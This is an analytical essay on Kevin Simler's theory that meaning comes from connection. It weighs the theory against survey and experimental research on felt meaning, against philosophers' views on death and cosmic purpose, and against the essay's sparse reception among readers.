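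Schmidtz gives a reason to distrust people's refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine. Achievements feel good partly because we believe that the achievement matters and the feeling doesn't, so we have a motive to say that we aren't after the feeling. A short visit also doesn't seem objectionable, and Nozick later allowed that limited use of the machine might be acceptable.

Simler proposes a formula that he calls dramatically oversimplified: "Life satisfaction = pleasure + meaning". He keeps the two separate because people often have to trade one for the other, as parents and martyrs do when they give up pleasure for meaning, and because people can be wrong about meaning in a way that they can't be about pleasure.

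The formula doesn't fit Simler's argument about the machine, though. Satisfaction is a feeling, so only felt meaning can add to it. An employee with a false sense of mission is as satisfied as if the mission were real. The machine supplies both pleasure and felt meaning, so by the formula everyone should plug in. To get the answer he wants, Simler has to put real meaning on the right-hand side and something like "how good a life is to choose" on the left. That formula is also reasonable, but it is about value, so no survey of satisfaction could confirm it.

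### What people report

The psychological evidence is about the feeling of meaning, and some of it supports Simler. Baumeister and colleagues surveyed 397 adults three times over a month. Participants rated how happy and how meaningful their lives were, using their own understanding of both words. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.63 and 0.70), so the researchers looked for what predicted each after statistically controlling for the other.

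| | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Being a giver | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Trying to help the needy | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Time caring for children (parents only) | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Stress | 0.18 | −0.47 |

The results for giving, helping and childcare are what Simler would expect, since all three are arrows pointing outwards. Being a taker had no reliable link with meaning. The results also support his separation of meaning from pleasure, although parents who spend more time with their children were not clearly less happy.

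Feeling connected predicted happiness at least as well as it predicted meaning, so it can't be what distinguishes meaning from happiness. Doing things for other people looks like a better candidate, but the effect is modest. Its correlation with meaning after controlling for happiness is 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the remaining differences in meaning.

Baumeister and colleagues call their findings tentative because they tested many correlations, some of which may have arisen by chance. The British Psychological Society adds that the findings are specific to North American culture. A survey like this also can't establish cause, since people who already find life meaningful may be more willing to help. *Social connectedness* (2016) offers related evidence from a representative British sample, in which a sense of meaning predicted later behaviour such as joining voluntary associations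 and getting married.

Experiments deal with this problem better. *Alone and Without Purpose* (Stillman et al., 2009) reports four studies with 643 people in total. In one, a confederate watched each participant's videotaped introduction and then refused to meet them. In another, the other players in a computerised ball-tossing game left the participant out. In both studies, excluded participants then rated life as less meaningful than the comparison groups did. In a third study, loneliness predicted low meaning better than other strong predictors did. The fourth suggested that exclusion makes life feel less meaningful by reducing people's sense of purpose, value and self-worth, three of the needs in Baumeister's theory.

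So losing a connection can cause a loss of felt meaning. The participants' view of life as a whole got worse when some strangers wouldn't throw them a ball, even though their jobs, families and influence on the world hadn't changed. This supports Simler's idea that people respond to cues of connection, but it counts against using the feeling as a guide to how connected they really are. The direction is also a problem for Simler, because his arrows represent what a person does to others, while the participants suffered from what others did to them.

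Mood also affects how meaningful life feels. *Social Threats, Happiness, and the Dynamics of Meaning in Life Judgments* (Hicks, Schlegel and King, 2010) reports three studies with 282 participants, in which people prompted to think about loneliness relied more on their mood, and less on their social lives, when judging whether life was meaningful. In a fourth study, 138 people reported every five days over 20 days. On days when their need for close relationships went unmet, their sense of meaning depended strongly on how good they felt. Connection is therefore one source of the feeling among others, and people seem to rely on mood instead when they lack connection. This might explain some of the meaning in a song that someone hears alone.

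None of these studies tested Simler's definition itself, but such a test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give everyone the same dull task, such as labelling photographs, and tell some people that nobody will use the labels, others that one hospital will, others that a hundred hospitals will, and a final group that an army will use them to choose targets. If Simler is right about the feeling, reported meaning should rise with the number of hospitals even when mood and company stay the same, and it should fall if participants later learn that nobody used their work. The army group would show whether people's sense of meaning already counts harmful connections as negative.

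## Using the essay against existential worry, and how readers took it

On Melting Asphalt, Simler calls the essay a personal project that some readers might find useful. He didn't write it to comfort anyone, and he says the big existential questions have never plagued him. In an endnote he adds that he is only in his thirties and expects the worry to return "with a vengeance." Still, someone who worries about death or a pointless job can find a procedure in the essay for dealing with that worry.

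1. Name the context in which your life seems pointless. "Nothing I do matters" leaves out where it doesn't matter. A nurse's shift can matter to her patients and make no difference to another galaxy.
2. Work out whether you doubt a fact or an axiomatic source. You can check whether anyone would notice if you quit, but not whether patients matter.
3. If you doubt a fact, look for arrows you have missed or could add. Simler's suggestions include having children, helping other people, joining a community and choosing work with some lasting effect.
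4. If you are still dissatisfied, face the choice Simler offers. You can try to make a difference to the world, or you can learn to "face the void without flinching" and find peace in "simple being".

The second step should also allow for a possibility Simler doesn't consider, which is that the worry sometimes has an ordinary cause, such as debt, exhaustion, loneliness or depression, even when people attribute it to the universe. The universe was just as large and doomed a year ago, so if the worry began last month, something else probably changed. It helps to ask whether you would still be worried if the rest of your life were going well. Hicks and colleagues' finding that people relied more on their mood after thinking about loneliness is another reason to check.

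Simler takes the idea of simple being from Alan Watts, who compared existence to a dance, which people do for its own sake and not to reach a particular spot on the floor. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut was blunter: "We are here on Earth to fart around." Simler isn't sure he could live like this. He thinks people's brains evolved to seek meaning, so play alone won't satisfy them. Choosing simple being means giving up that craving, and he doesn't explain how to do it. His endnotes mention two other responses that he calls very popular: self-deception, and palliation with drugs, television or video games.

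The choice is less stark than he suggests, because his own formula adds pleasure to meaning, and a person can both volunteer and dance. Dancing may not be pointless either. In *Ultimate Meaning*, the philosopher Weinberg (2021) argues that even activities with no natural end point have a purpose outside themselves. People run for the exhilaration, for example, which is separate from the running. *Just Live* (2024), in the Dublin Review of Books, offers a more cheerful defence of simple being, treating "It has no meaning" as a celebratory answer to the question of what life means.

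### Death

Simler writes that death forces people to consider a context in which they no longer exist, where most of what mattered during their lives will mean little. A widow might spend her last years restoring clocks for her own pleasure and teaching a neighbour's son to read. When she dies, her enjoyment of the clocks ends, but the boy can still read. For Simler, the meaning of her life lies in arrows like the one from her teaching to the boy's reading, and he thinks this is why people talk so much about leaving a legacy.

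This may help someone who is afraid of being forgotten, because influence doesn't depend on credit. The boy may forget who taught him and still read to his own children. It helps much less with the fear of no longer existing. In *Neutral Nihilism*, the philosopher Tartaglia (2025) suspects that this second fear causes most dread of nihilism. He imagines a superior being who says you will die in a week unless you write and post ten thousand letters. When you have finished nine thousand, it tells you it was joking and will kill you anyway. Tartaglia thinks a believer who had counted on eternal life would feel much the same on learning that nihilism was true.

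Legacies also fade, which is a bigger problem for Simler than he admits. He says an affair loses most of its meaning if it leads to nothing, but given enough time, everything leads to nothing. By his reasoning, the widow's reading lessons would also lose most of their meaning once human extinction erased their effects, just as the affair did when the lovers separated.

Tartaglia avoids this problem because he doesn't think an ending takes away the value of what came before it. To him, dismissing achievements because they won't last is like refusing a meal because it will end, and a life that everyone has forgotten still had value while it lasted. Simler could say something similar by treating the present as a context of its own. He would then have to accept that the affair was as meaningful at the time as the lovers thought.

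### A failing company

Simler also describes a business on its third round of layoffs, where people start to dread that their work has no point. On his evolutionary account, the dread is a useful warning. An accountant who feels it at such a company should first check its finances, since the rumours may be exaggerated. If the company really will close in six months, she can see her work in the context of her colleagues' futures instead of the company's. She can still make sure they get their final wages and help them find other jobs.

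Suppose she regards both the company and her colleagues as meaningful in themselves, with a score of 1 each. If her work affects only the company, with a strength of 0.8, the formula from the hospital example gives it a score of 0.4, and bankruptcy lowers that to 0. If she divides the same effort equally between the company and her colleagues, her work still scores 0.4 at first, but bankruptcy lowers it only to 0.2.

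Her dread could still mislead her. Simler contrasts the failing business with the early days of a promising venture, when possibilities keep opening up. So the feeling he describes seems to depend on whether prospects are growing or shrinking, which is different from how much influence someone has. An accountant who protects fifty people's wages at a dying company may do more good than one who files expenses at a growing one, though the second job probably feels better.

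The dread is also of little use to people who already know they are in a dead end but can't leave. This is true of the workers Simler sympathises with in doomed parts of the economy, who have comforts that rival those of ancient royalty but are watching their communities disappear.

### The end of the universe

Simler accepts that the universe will end in heat death, that everything people have made will dissipate, and that humanity is negligible in size and energy use. He takes consolation in human beings and their societies being, as far as anyone knows, the most complex structures in the universe. He thinks the surface of the Earth has more worth studying than the rest of the universe combined. Humans are also the only known creatures that can keep accumulating knowledge on a large scale. He quotes Watts's line that through our eyes "the universe is perceiving itself". Simler prefers this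 view to thinking of humans as pond scum, though he isn't sure any of it is worth much as an ultimate purpose.

Simler's definition doesn't support this pleasant thought, because complexity isn't a connection. In the context of the universe, a civilisation that never affects anything beyond its own planet is a causal dead-end, however intricate it is.

A better response to existential worry is to name the context in which meaning is being judged. After the heat death of the universe, there will be no patients, no friends and nothing else that could be meaningful in itself, so every action scores 0 in that context. Because the kindest and cruellest lives score the same, that context is useless for deciding how to live.

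The blogger coyotespike, in *Patterned Meaning and Polytheistic Materialism*, challenges the same worry by spelling out its missing premise. People notice that they are insignificant compared with the cosmos and conclude that their lives are meaningless. This follows only if a life has to matter to the cosmos to mean anything, and coyotespike sees no reason to believe that. Coyotespike also asks why anyone should care about mattering to a cosmos that is indifferent to them.

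Some meanings depend on larger ones. Coyotespike's example is bringing your wife coffee in bed, which means little if she plans to divorce you that afternoon. But most meanings are only loosely tied together, in "a network, not a house of cards", so the fate of an empire doesn't make a particular meal less enjoyable. By Simler's definition, though, this holds only for people with more than one axiomatic source. If every arrow in your life leads to God, or to one company or one child, losing that source means losing the rest of your meaning too. Simler imagines it must be "gut-wrenching" to trade heaven for oblivion. The practical lesson is to care about several things that don't depend on one another.

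### Where the method can hurt

Simler considers a life least meaningful if its end makes no difference to the world, perhaps that of a hermit in the woods or a person who works in obscurity and leaves no children. The most meaningful lives are those on which everything depends, such as Jesus's or Harry Potter's. Readers who are housebound, childless or long unemployed can easily place themselves near the bottom of this scale. But Simler doesn't need to put them so low, because if human life is an axiomatic source, the hermit's life still scores 1 in his formula, even with no arrows.

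A depressed reader shouldn't apply the removal test to their own life. Depression can make people underestimate how much others value them, so they are likely to get a false answer to an already dangerous question. Anyone thinking about suicide needs a doctor or a crisis line, which a theory of meaning can't replace.

Even readers who aren't depressed may find the scale oppressive. Tartaglia tells the story of Wendy Syfret, the journalist who wrote *The Sunny Nihilist* (2021). The pressure to live a meaningful life had worn her down so badly that one evening she doubled over on her way home from work, gasping for breath. She felt better as soon as it occurred to her that she was "just a chunk of meat hurtling through space on a rock". Syfret complains that the idea of meaning "creates hierarchies" in how people spend their time, and Simler's ranking of lives is one. Tartaglia replies that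 Syfret's relief came from dropping a belief that had made her miserable, and that someone who dropped a more comforting belief might have felt worse.

Simler's advice to seek "network centrality" carries a similar risk. According to *Preliminary Rules for Discussing Meaning*, a blog essay on how meaning works, many people treat career success as an ultimate meaning without realising it, and so undervalue their relationships. Someone who counts connections could easily make this mistake, since a large audience offers more of them than a family does.

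Simler also writes that the prospect of humans spreading through the galaxy creates meaning on an epic scale, because what people do today would then have cosmic consequences. If so, bad news about humanity's prospects takes meaning away from the present. If someone lowers their estimate of humanity's chance of reaching the stars from 50% to 5%, the cosmic part of their work loses nine tenths of its expected value, although their patients or pupils benefit as much as before. The few people who might prevent extinction gain meaning from the danger, like the heroes in Simler's favourite stories, but everyone else loses it. A reader with this fear would do better to judge their work by the people it affects now. The galactic future wouldn't solve the problem permanently, because it also ends in heat death.

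### Whether the lack of a point is sad

Simler finds it easy to live without Ultimate Meaning. Weinberg thinks people should be "very, very sad" about its absence, and her argument doesn't depend on physics. She defines the point of an effort as a valued end outside the effort. Shelter is the point of building a hut, and your grandmother's happiness is the point of being nice to her. But leading a life is also an effort, she argues, and your life includes everything you value, so nothing outside it can serve as its point.

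If Weinberg is right, Simler's outward arrows can't help with this problem. She says that helping other people, or future generations, doesn't solve it, because once the world is good enough you can still ask what comes next. Heaven, in her view, only postpones the question. She argues that philosophers who recommend unreachable goals are hiding the problem, since nobody gets far enough to face it. She thinks people have plenty of what she calls Everyday Meaning, but they also put years of tedious work into running their lives as a whole, such as keeping up the supply of dental floss, and it makes sense to want that work to have a point too.

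The weak step is her claim that your life includes all your ends. She counts the joy of playing with your children as separate from the playing, even though you get it while you play. By the same standard, love could be separate from the effort of leading a life, even though you find it while you are alive. She seems to use "life" first for an effort and then for everything the effort brings about, and a daughter who outlives you isn't part of your life in either sense.

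Course notes from Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) raise a different question: if people could get validation from outside their lives, what would it be like? This is a good question for anyone who wants the universe's approval, but it is less effective against Weinberg, who says explicitly that the problem doesn't come from taking an outside perspective. Chapman has less patience with this whole style of argument, and in *Comments on “No meaning of life as a whole”* agreed with a reader who complained that philosophy reduces interesting questions to "overly simplistic schemata".

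Tartaglia agrees that life has no cosmic purpose but thinks this is neither good nor bad, just as it would be neither good nor bad if dinosaurs had been brightly coloured. When we call something pointless, we are usually criticising it for failing to serve some goal. If the cosmos has no goals, human life isn't failing to serve them. He imagines two artists who lead identical lives devoted to beauty, one in a world where creating beauty is the meaning of life and the other in a world with no such meaning. The second artist has missed nothing she has reason to care about.

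This is a good reply to someone who feels that the universe has judged them a failure, but a weaker one to Weinberg, since people can regret lacking something without having failed at anything. Tartaglia says that missing out on cosmic purpose is as trivial as missing out on a life expectancy of 150 years. Yet he also predicts that life-extension technology will be a huge commercial success, so he must expect people to mind missing out on those years. For a worried reader, this disagreement matters less than the two philosophers' shared view that saving a drowning child or being kind to your grandmother is worth doing even without cosmic purpose.

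### What readers made of it

The essay has left very little public trace. On 28 October 2016, a Blogspot blog reposted part of Simler's (2016) introduction, including Vonnegut's joke and Simler's hope of making the word "meaning" respectable to materialists, but stopping before the definition. Searches for discussion on Hacker News, Reddit and LessWrong, and for replies by Chapman or Perry, turn up nothing else. Search engines miss a lot, especially old comments, so readers may well have discussed it somewhere.

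*Networks of Meaning* reaches almost the same definition as Simler's by a different route, saying that things are meaningful "because they are connected to other meaningful things". Its writer credits Baumeister and the Australian novelist Gerald Murnane. Murnane had to speak on a panel about contemporary art, which he knew nothing about. Smooth stones on the gallery floor reminded him of a rocky bay he had feared as a child, and he told the audience that "meaning for me was connection". A commenter on the post objected that countless connections mean nothing, such as the fact that the grass and a mouse pad are both green, and this objection also applies to Simler's definition.

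The puzzle that prompted Simler's essay still confuses people. In *What is David Chapman talking about when he talks about “meaning”*, the LessWrong user SpectrumDT discusses Chapman's examples, including two strangers who pass in the street and both look back. SpectrumDT understands that the look conveys interest but can't see how it relates to nihilism. Simler's definition offers an answer, that the look is meaningful because of what it might lead to, but nobody in the thread mentions him.

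In a follow-up dialogue about Meaningness, SpectrumDT asks how a theory of this kind could make anything feel more meaningful. Gordon Seidoh Worley, defending Chapman, concedes that it might not. He says that very few people solve the problem through theory alone, and that he and Chapman both solved it through Buddhism. If he is right, Simler's definition may help people identify what is wrong without making them feel any better.

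Some readers say related ideas have helped them. Coyotespike had spent several years as a nihilist without realizing it, taking up one project after another and losing faith in each, and credits Chapman's work with breaking the cycle. Morrison, in *the optimistic nihilists*, mentions a piece called "How I Use Optimistic Nihilism to Manage Depression" and an American psychotherapy service that recommends the belief as "incredibly empowering". These are personal accounts and advertising, so they can't show whether the ideas caused any improvement. No reader seems to have said publicly that Simler's essay eased their existential worry, and nobody has tested whether it does.
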